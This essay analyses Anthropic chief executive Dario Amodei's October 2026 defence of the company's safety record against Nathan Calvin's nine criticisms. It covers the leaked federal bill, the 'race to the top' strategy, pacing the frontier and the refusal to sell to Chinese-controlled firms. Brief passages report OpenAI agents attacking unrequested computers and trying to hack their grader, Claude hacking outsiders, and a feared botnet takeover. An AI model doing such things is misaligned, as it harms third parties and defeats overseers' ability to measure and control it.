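# Dario Amodei's October 2026 defence of Anthropic's safety record and its policy on sales to China

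## What Amodei said in October 2026, and what he was answering

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and that other businesses build into their products. On 21 October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its cofounders, published a long post on X in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin had listed nine things that he thought contradicted Anthropic's claims about safety. Amodei responded with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer and had hurt the company commercially. One was refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Fox News covered the post that morning under a headline about "sales to China".

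In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recounts that he started as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research, and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He then worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left at the end of 2020 with colleagues who became his cofounders, a departure he described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He told Kahn (2025), who profiled him for *Fortune*, that the founders at first had no idea how Anthropic would make money. By the time of the profile, Kahn counted the company among the leading rivals of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an American company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by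 27 October 2026 it had filed an S-1, the document American companies submit to the regulator before offering shares to the public.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable in existence at a given time. A model can lose that status when someone releases a better one. Staying at the frontier is expensive, and Amodei's defence depends heavily on the idea that a safety-minded company does more good there than behind it.

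Amodei had defended the company in public before. In October 2025, he issued a statement through Anthropic after a published talk by his cofounder Jack Clark set off a quarrel about regulatory capture, meaning a company's pushing for rules that suit it (404 Media). The statement already cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Over the weekend of 15 and 16 August 2026, he posted at length on X, where he rarely appears (Fortune, 2026), to defend Anthropic's approach to regulation and to talking about AI's risks. In the text archived by The Code, he argues that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller competitors.

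The people Amodei was arguing with on those occasions mostly thought Anthropic favoured regulation too much. Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, by contrast complains that Anthropic doesn't live up to what it professes. Amodei says in his reply that he is a fan of the "investigative work" Calvin has done on behalf of AI safety.

### The leaked bill and the five days after it

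On Friday 16 October Politico published a draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Many AI safety advocates criticised the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the rival bill of Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it read as though Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Hashim also pointed to Anthropic's long-standing argument that it should lead in AI partly because leading companies have influence in Washington and can use it to argue for adequate laws. A weak draft was therefore more embarrassing for Anthropic than for a company that had never made that argument.

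Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered on X on or about 18 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes much of what he wrote. According to Cimino, federal policymakers had wanted to know what the company's published policy proposals would look like as a bill, so Anthropic translated them into a draft and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. He said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, including ideas from a recent essay by Amodei on pacing the development of frontier AI. Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn those ideas into policy language. Cimino agreed that parts of the draft could be better, went through four lines of criticism, and promised new wording on preemption (federal law overriding state law).

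This did not calm the critics. Cimino had treated the affair as a drafting problem, but Mowshowitz objected to the decision to circulate such a text at all. He argued that everyone in Washington understands a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for, so the draft showed what Anthropic would be content with, and better wording afterwards could not undo that.

Calvin objected along similar lines on Monday 19 October, complaining that Anthropic had yet to address the central problem (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). His criticism went well beyond the bill, which he listed alongside eight other things from the past year. Mowshowitz sums up the question behind the list as what Anthropic even is.

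By Tuesday the dispute had reached the general technology and political press. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company would revise the text. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, was now on the defensive. Amodei posted his reply early on Wednesday 21 October. It had more than 800,000 views when Constantin wrote about it the same day.

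### The two lists

Calvin's nine criticisms, put into plain words from the version that Mowshowitz gives, are these:

| No. | What Calvin held against Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has an in-house team designing its own chips. |
| 2 | It has made deals for $500 billion in computing power. |
| 3 | Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. |
| 4 | It spends massive amounts of computing power internally on speeding up AI research. |
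| 5 | Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandons the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. |
| 6 | It was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding on internal deployment. |
| 7 | It told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that a faulty setup explained Claude's hacking of outsiders better than misaligned goals did. |
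| 8 | It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accords on AI. |
| 9 | It shared a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. |

Entries 1 to 4 concern scale and speed. A company needs chips and computing power to train larger models, and a model that does part of the work of AI development can help it build the next model sooner. This is presumably why Calvin counts ordinary-looking investments as safety matters.

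The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in entry 5 is Anthropic's published set of rules for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic also publishes a separate frontier compliance framework to meet legal duties. Internal deployment means a company's own use of a model, before or without a public release. Entries 3 and 4 describe internal deployment on a large scale, so entry 6 is in effect a complaint that one of Anthropic's two documents does not restrict this activity.

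"Misaligned", in entry 7, describes a model whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended because of something in the model itself. A model that hacks a stranger's computer in pursuit of its own goals would be misaligned, but the letter had attributed the hacking to a human mistake in the setup. The accords in entry 8 are voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

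Amodei drew his own nine entries from the same twelve months:

| No. | What Amodei counted in Anthropic's favour |
|---|---|
| 1 | It played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and in other state laws. |
| 2 | It puts very strong safeguards on its models against biological misuse. |
| 3 | It held its Mythos-class models back from general release for about four months. |
| 4 | It published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out its proposals for AI law. |
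| 5 | It clashed with the US Department of War. |
| 6 | It supported export controls, government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly AI chips. |
| 7 | It refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. |
| 8 | It published extensive reports on its models, including the "cards" that document each one. |
| 9 | It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. |

The disadvantages he had in mind included political risk and harm to Anthropic's appeal to customers. He wrote that regulation was very unpopular at the time of SB 53 and that supporting it was perilous for the company, which had argued for a stronger law than the one California passed. Constantin reports his remarks that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. He justified the strictness by citing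 worrying results from "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model helps someone attempting a dangerous task, and possible attempts at bioweapons work that the company had seen and blocked.

Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models, which are notable for their skill at hacking. By Amodei's account, it first had them in February and released them generally only in June, once stronger safeguards against cyber misuse were ready. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. He thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also acknowledged that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive behind every one of the nine.

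Amodei's and Calvin's lists have the same number of entries, but their subjects overlap in only a few places. Amodei's first entry is a state safety law, and Calvin's last is a draft that would override parts of state law. Amodei's third is a delay imposed for fear of hacking, and Calvin's seventh is about how the company explained hacking that Claude had actually done.

### How Amodei sorted the criticisms

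Amodei began his reply by thanking Calvin for comments he called constructive and honest. He said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily, and he agreed that some of Calvin's examples "were mistakes by Anthropic". But he disagreed with the thrust of the post for two reasons. First, he said a good fraction of what Calvin criticised follows from the strategy he calls the "race to the top", competing at the frontier so that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. Second, he said the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year "far outweigh" the things on Calvin's list.

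That second argument does not require Calvin to be wrong about any entry. Amodei more or less conceded several and claimed that the balance still favours Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the nine entries fell into groups.

Entries 1 to 4 cover the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude and computing power to speed up AI development. Amodei described these as ordinary business and said they predate his call to pace the frontier. The dates matter because it looks awkward for a chief executive to ask for frontier development to proceed at a controlled pace while his company is buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

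Amodei defended entries 5 and 6, the rewritten RSP and the compliance framework, outright. He argued that both changes were necessary because the company needs flexibility.

Amodei said that entries 7 to 9 (the letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill) "could have been handled better", and he accepted responsibility for them. Constantin's report quoted "I take responsibility" in its headline. The admission was limited, though. Mowshowitz understood him to mean that a company in Anthropic's position should expect to make some errors, since the right number is not zero, and that a record like this one is therefore not obviously bad.

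All three entries Amodei conceded are things Anthropic said or circulated, two of them directly to Congress. He conceded nothing about how the company builds its models, how fast it builds them, or what its own safety rules require. On entries 3 to 6, he gave an explanation but did not promise any change.

Amodei gave more detail about the draft bill on 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond the intended scope of the work, and that he had not read the document himself. He described it as something short of a formal bill and acknowledged mistakes in the process. His account of where the draft came from agrees with the one Cimino gave in October, though Cimino did not go as far as saying that Amodei had not read it.

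### "Sales to China"

None of Calvin's nine criticisms mentions China. The subject came into the exchange through Amodei's own list, as something he was proud of.

The Fox News version is hard to reconcile with this. On the morning of 21 October, *Live updates* (Mack, 2026), a running page about AI regulation before the midterm elections, carried the headline "Anthropic CEO defends record on safety, sales to China". The photo caption described Amodei as "under scrutiny for deals with China" and called this an issue for American national security. Anyone who saw only those two lines would conclude that Anthropic sells to China and that Amodei had defended the sales, but in his reply he defended turning such customers away. Constantin, covering the same post on the same day, reported that Anthropic had "turned away PRC-controlled firms" (firms controlled by the People's Republic of China).

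The headline's phrase "record on sales to China" could mean a record of refusing such sales, and an editor condensing a long post may have meant only that. "Deals with China" is harder to read that way because it presupposes that there were deals. Neither the headline nor the caption names one, and it remains unclear which deals, if any, Fox News had in mind.

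## Why Anthropic says a safety-minded company must be among the leaders

Amodei told Calvin that much of what he disliked followed from a strategy Anthropic had followed for years, the race to the top. He gave his fullest account of it about six weeks later, in the second of his essays on pacing the frontier. He writes there that a careful company can make the whole industry safer in three ways. It can publish safety techniques for others to adopt. Its responsible practices can attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices. And its detailed public analyses of risk can help society oversee everyone who builds AI.

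Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because they admired a particular practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because rivals respond to market pressure without anyone having to coordinate them.

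Between 2023 and September 2026, Anthropic added commercial success to what it wanted to demonstrate. *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 strategy statement, gave the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and said it had concentrated on releasing safety research. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei called the four years since he left OpenAI almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. His first example was Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "middle way" between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show that a company can build carefully and still do well, and so lead AI companies to compete on safety.

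Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until around the end of August 2026, describes a larger change in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able rather than safer. By his account, it then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and over time came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zarkesh joined more than three years after the company started, so he can't have seen the earliest stage himself.

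### Two similar arguments

Amodei also believes a version of the common argument that someone worse would build a dangerous technology anyway. In the September essay, he says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. That argument depends only on Anthropic's models being safer than whatever would take their place, so it would hold even if rivals learned nothing from Anthropic. In his reply to Calvin, however, Amodei relied on the race to the top, which is a claim about other companies' models.

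In the November essay, Amodei denies that the point of leading is to win outright. He says the race to the top does not mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before others finish an unsafe one.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, infers something similar from the company's behaviour. In CA23's account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use its lead for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finally, it would complete an "intelligence explosion", very rapid self-improvement by AI, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that is supposed to end the danger from AI for good.

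CA23 argues that this plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic is likely to have a lead of less than a month in which to pause. The Mythos delay probably used up part of the several-month lead that Amodei claimed for early 2026, leaving less for a later pause. CA23 concedes that the plan is one of very few that anyone has worked out in full, and that it might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI turned out to be negligible. If Amodei's description of the strategy is right, the objection about the short lead mostly doesn't apply, because a company can lead by example without being far enough ahead to pause.

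Laid out in steps, Amodei's argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Rivals copy good safety practices.
2. They copy a leading company more than one that trails.
3. Leading requires chips, computing power and fast research.
4. Copying removes more risk than the faster race adds.

### Whether rivals copy Anthropic

Critics doubted early on that other labs would copy Anthropic's safety work. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's *Core Views*, Matuschak asked why other labs would pay any attention to that work. He also thought that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to go faster, and that Anthropic had not discussed these incentives.

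Amodei's story about recruits is in effect an answer, since AI companies compete for the same people and care what those people want. The story is hard to check because he calls the practice "X" and doesn't name one that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but sees how it could mislead. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may praise X for that reason. The company they turn down then overestimates how much X matters to recruits.

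The best public evidence that other companies copied Anthropic is probably their safety frameworks. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework share structural features with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But he adds that all three companies faced similar regulatory pressure and may have written similar documents independently.

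Practices that no law requires are more informative, and the record on those is worse for Amodei. Some rivals use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, which they could hardly do if they had matched those safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, while Anthropic still supports them. Both the safeguards and support for export controls are on Amodei's own list.

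Outside evaluators are a more encouraging case. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Before the end of the month, the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. Because the government was involved, this is better evidence of Anthropic's influence on policy than of rivals copying what they admire, and Anthropic may not have influenced the accord.

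Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs raised the idea of slowing down before Anthropic's management did. In late July they signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. Within days, the heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, had responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026; Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). Amodei may well have made it easier for them to support a slowdown publicly.

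OpenAI has also gone first on at least one disclosure. It published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and so roughly indicate how advanced it is. Zarkesh calls these figures some of the most closely guarded information at frontier labs and says OpenAI published them without any assurance that competitors would do the same. If the race to the top works as Amodei says, Anthropic need not always be the company that others follow.

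Dubach proposes answering the question by comparing how quickly frontier capabilities spread with how quickly safety practices do. He thought the evidence up to May 2026 leaned towards capabilities spreading faster. A later case suggests the same. Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model in February. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Rivals had roughly the same eight months to match Anthropic's biological safeguards.

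None of this rules out copying. CA23, who rejects the strategy, still thinks Anthropic has probably led some competitors to adopt better safety practices than they otherwise would have. A practice probably spreads when it helps a company recruit or satisfy a regulator, but not when it drives customers away. Customers can also lead Anthropic to weaken its own practices. Zarkesh says the company decided to end zero data retention, under which it does not keep customers' data, and then reversed the decision. He counts the reversal as a case of a safety policy giving way to competitive pressure.

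### Whether the copying needs a leader

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. He called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. Constantin reported him as saying the strategy works only at the frontier, which is stronger than what Amodei wrote. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent when a company is not the leader, though less powerfully.

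Leading probably brings some advantages. According to Dubach's account of the theory, being at the frontier helps Anthropic hire the best alignment researchers and gives it credibility with policymakers. CA23 also describes commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy. A safety practice is also more persuasive when the company using it is plainly doing well, because its success shows that caution need not ruin a business.

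But Dubach also argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. A struggling company may copy the market leader's safety rules, or it may decide that laxer rules are its best chance of winning customers back. The rivals that advertise against Anthropic's biological safeguards have apparently chosen laxer rules.

Mowshowitz concludes from Amodei's footnote that a company can race to the top from second place, or from a tie for first. This conflicts with the eighth entry on Calvin's list, a comment made after the White House accords that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin attributes the comment to Anthropic but doesn't name the speaker.

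Read literally, the comment contradicts Amodei's footnote. It is also much stronger than the claim that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier, since several companies can be at the frontier but only one can be first. If two companies sincerely believed that safety was impossible from second place, they would have to race each other for the sake of safety. The comment was also awkward for the occasion, because joint commitments like the accords are one way to get safety from whichever company is second.

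### What it takes to lead

The first four items on Calvin's list are about what it takes to stay ahead: the chip team, the $500 billion in computing deals, Claude's 26% share of development tasks and the computing power used for research.

Having its own chips would make Anthropic less dependent on suppliers. Dubach counts Nvidia's chief executive, with whom Amodei has quarrelled in public, among the two or three people who can directly affect how much computing power Anthropic gets. As of May 2026, Dubach put Anthropic's commitments for computing power through 2028 at about $78 billion. Calvin's figure of $500 billion may cover a longer period, so the total did not necessarily grow more than sixfold in five months. Even the smaller figure is more than 600 times the $124 million Anthropic raised in its first big funding round in 2021.

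The figure for Claude's share of the work became widely known in September. Cirrone and Hagstrom (2026) reported it for Fox News on the 18th in *Anthropic's Claude leads more than a quarter of company's artificial intelligence R&D*, along with the company's statement that Claude still works under human guidance and supervision. The figure alone is little evidence of how much Claude speeds up the research. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks but people still did all the slow and difficult ones, the research might hardly go faster.

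On 5 November, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press on an analysis by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Anthropic had invited METR to examine about eleven weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and to interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance.

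This is better evidence than either side had offered before. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The finding is narrower than the headlines, which said that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast. METR's estimate is about tasks with clear instructions, and models could be improving more slowly at work where somebody first has to define the problem.

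Amodei answers that all this is ordinary business and predates his call to pace the frontier, which is partly fair. But a contract for computing power is a commitment about the future, and chips that a company ordered in the spring will train models long after the September essay. If the computing deals are part of the race to the top, they also count among its drawbacks, and pointing out that other companies make similar deals is a weak defence.

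Amodei's September essay is mixed evidence on whether safety research needs the very best model. He writes that studying the risks of 2023's models was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, which suggests that researchers need highly capable systems. But he also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. If so, safety researchers already have plenty to study, and the case for building the next model quickly has to rest on influence over rivals.

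### The call to slow down

Amodei published that essay on 12 September 2026, about a month into the period METR examined. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had tried to map the risks of AI and begin a "battle plan" against them. By September he thought that preventing risks was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei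 feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

His proposal has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
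- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have. It does not mean halting training. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

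METR's finding does not show that Anthropic ignored its own chief executive. The comparison is with a year earlier, so most of the acceleration may have happened before September, and a company could double its pace over twelve months while slowing slightly in the last two. Amodei had also conditioned most of the slowing on agreement with others. METR could make its estimate because Anthropic had let it in, which is the kind of access he was asking every company to give. What the finding does confirm is that he was describing his own company when he warned about AI speeding up AI research. (In late November, Anthropic went further and delayed a major training run.)

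His critics found the combination hard to accept. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry, and Amodei in particular, decide how fast it should go. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years working on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In November the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement in which prominent figures said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first".

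### Whether the gain exceeds the harm

In the November essay, Amodei says leading creates a real tension, because a company in front can do more to make others improve but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has handled this imperfectly for six years, but that its record validates the strategy overall.

To illustrate that judgement with made-up numbers, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic, and copying cuts it by 20%, to 8%. If Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race and so raises the risk by 25%, the chance returns to 10% and the strategy hasn't reduced it. In general, if copying cuts the risk by a fraction *c*, the strategy breaks even when the faster race raises the reduced risk by *c*/(1 − *c*), which in this example is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

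The answer depends a lot on what would have happened without Anthropic. If regulation would have produced half of the 20% cut anyway, Anthropic can claim only a 10% cut, and it breaks even at an increase of about 11%. Likewise, if OpenAI and Google would have raced just as hard without Anthropic, it has added little risk.

The claim that Anthropic has to lead is harder to support than the claim that it should exist. Suppose Anthropic could cut a 10% risk by 15% from second place without speeding up the race at all, or by 20% from first place. Leading would then lower the risk from 8.5% to 8%, but a faster race would cancel that benefit if it caused a relative increase in risk of just over 6%.

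Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and people's guesses depend on how much they think good practice can achieve. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. If he is right, the benefit of rivals copying Anthropic's safety practices could outweigh the harm from a great deal of extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks that what Anthropic considers the "top" is still woefully inadequate. In his view, Anthropic makes a bad trade when it draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence along with a race towards a safety standard that wouldn't be enough.

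### Soares and Zarkesh

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026), to the excuse that AI companies cannot stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. He says he has no confident answer on whether building the technology is moral in that situation. But he is confident that anyone who builds it takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the situation.

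Soares doesn't think Amodei does this. One of his examples is a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

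Amodei could reply that the race to the top is an attempt to change the situation, and that his pacing proposal is a more direct one. That seems to me a reasonable answer to the charge that he is doing nothing. It is less convincing against the charge that he could do more, because people who hear different levels of alarm in his essays and his interviews have less reason to demand the laws he says are necessary.

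Zarkesh objects to what the strategy does to the people who carry it out. He argues that if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by its distrust of its competitors, so it also has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially OpenAI. Zarkesh believes that the company has significantly accelerated the race, and that its hawkish attitude to competitors and to China has hampered cooperation.

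He concedes more than most critics do. He believes the founders' motives were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He credits Anthropic with setting important precedents on safety and transparency, doing valuable alignment research, and making recent sacrifices, including the embedded evaluators and the delayed training run. He also accepts that a competitive position brings real influence over the industry.

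Yet he thinks Anthropic is wasting some of that influence. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, he wrote that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hoped to influence. He also complained that Amodei had given only one sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) likewise suggests that Anthropic's standards need trust to spread, and that this trust is missing.

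Amodei's recruiting mechanism works without trust, because a company that dislikes Anthropic will still adopt a practice if it keeps losing good candidates over it. Pacing does require trust, because a company that slows down gives something up and has to believe that its competitors are doing the same. Zarkesh expects ambiguities and judgement calls under any agreement, even with evaluators inside every company. He also concedes that OpenAI may favour a limit defined by perplexity because it would suit the company, and that perplexity is only a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Anthropic would therefore have respectable reasons to reject such a limit, and he doubts that even Anthropic could easily tell those reasons apart from its wish to stay ahead.

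## Decisions that cost Anthropic money, and what they show about its motives

When Amodei told Calvin that the past year's sacrifices far outweigh the things on Calvin's list, he was treating lost money as evidence of sincerity. Turning away revenue is harder to fake than concern about risk expressed in essays, which any company can publish. Economists call such a choice a costly signal. It is good evidence if the cost is real, outsiders can see it, and a company that wanted only profit would have chosen differently.

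A company that cares only about profit will still make a decision that costs it money if it gains more through a better reputation, easier hiring or goodwill in Washington. The decision is therefore evidence of concern for safety only when it costs more than it brings back. Suppose a delay costs $3 billion. If the resulting reputation is worth $1 billion, only a company that values the extra safety at more than $2 billion will accept the delay. If the reputation is worth $4 billion, a company that cares only about profit will accept it too, so outsiders can't learn anything about a company's motives from the delay.

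Outsiders can learn about a company's motives from a sacrifice only if they know about it, but publicity also improves the company's reputation. A sacrifice that comes out by accident years later is therefore better evidence of those motives than one that a chief executive lists on X.

Anthropic's sacrifices should be judged by what the company expected to lose when it made them, because its sales grew so fast in 2026 that the losses can look trivial in hindsight. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) gives quarter-on-quarter revenue growth of 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second, when revenue reached $11.6 billion. That implies about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and only about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic was holding back its Mythos-class models and fighting the Pentagon during this growth, so neither can have done much visible damage to its total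 sales. But both may have cost it billions in revenue, and nobody in February could be sure the growth was coming.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that should accept far larger losses than any on his list, so the nine decisions are also compatible with a milder concern than the one he professes. Amodei would presumably answer with the race to the top, arguing that a company that sacrifices too much falls behind the frontier and loses its influence. That answer is consistent, but it also means that Anthropic's strategy limits how much evidence of sincerity its losses can ever provide.

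### Ulterior motives

Amodei replied that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the nine decisions, and he is right that this is too easy. A critic could dismiss Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back as marketing, but could also have called the company greedy if it had released Mythos in February. Because a critic could suspect Anthropic's motives in both cases, the suspicion gives no reason to doubt either choice.

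Some suspicions that a costly decision had a hidden benefit for Anthropic can be checked. Rivals have similar customers and face similar lawsuits, so if they made the same choice, profit probably explains it. Another check is whether the supposed benefit could plausibly have been worth the money.

The nine decisions are weaker evidence of sincerity than their number suggests, because a single commercial motive could explain them all. A company might expect businesses and governments to pay more for AI from a supplier they trust. Suppose each decision is twice as likely to come from a sincere company as from one that wants only profit. If the nine were independent, together they would favour sincerity by 2⁹, or 512 to 1. If the same commercial motive could explain all nine, the whole list may favour sincerity by little more than a single decision does, or about 2 to 1. Amodei also chose the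 nine himself from the many decisions Anthropic made that year, which further weakens them as evidence.

Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, partly in ways the public can't easily see. This differs from the cynical objection, because a decision made without a real alternative isn't evidence of good or bad motives.

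### The Mythos delay

The delay that Amodei described ran from February to June 2026, but outsiders could watch only its second half. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, dates the announcement of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using the model in defensive cybersecurity, to 7 April. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

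The public restriction therefore lasted nine weeks. For the period before April, outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account. Every developer also spends some time testing a new model before selling it, so part of February and March would have passed without a general release anyway. Anthropic probably added less than four months to the ordinary wait, and only that added delay counts as a sacrifice.

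The value of those months depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which is hard to judge from outside. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits, about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. Amodei's phrase "several-month model lead" therefore looks fair for hacking if GLM-5.3 is the comparison, but OpenAI or Google may have caught up sooner. The exploit comparison also doesn't show whether Mythos was equally far ahead at the ordinary office and programming work that most customers pay for, where most of the lost sales would have been.

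Anthropic gave up sales during the delay, but its own staff had access to the model from February. Nolan reports that the company acknowledges in its stock-market filing that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research. A developer that delays selling a model can still use it to build the next one. For somebody with Calvin's concerns, which are largely about internal use and the speed of AI research, this is a serious limit on what Anthropic gave up.

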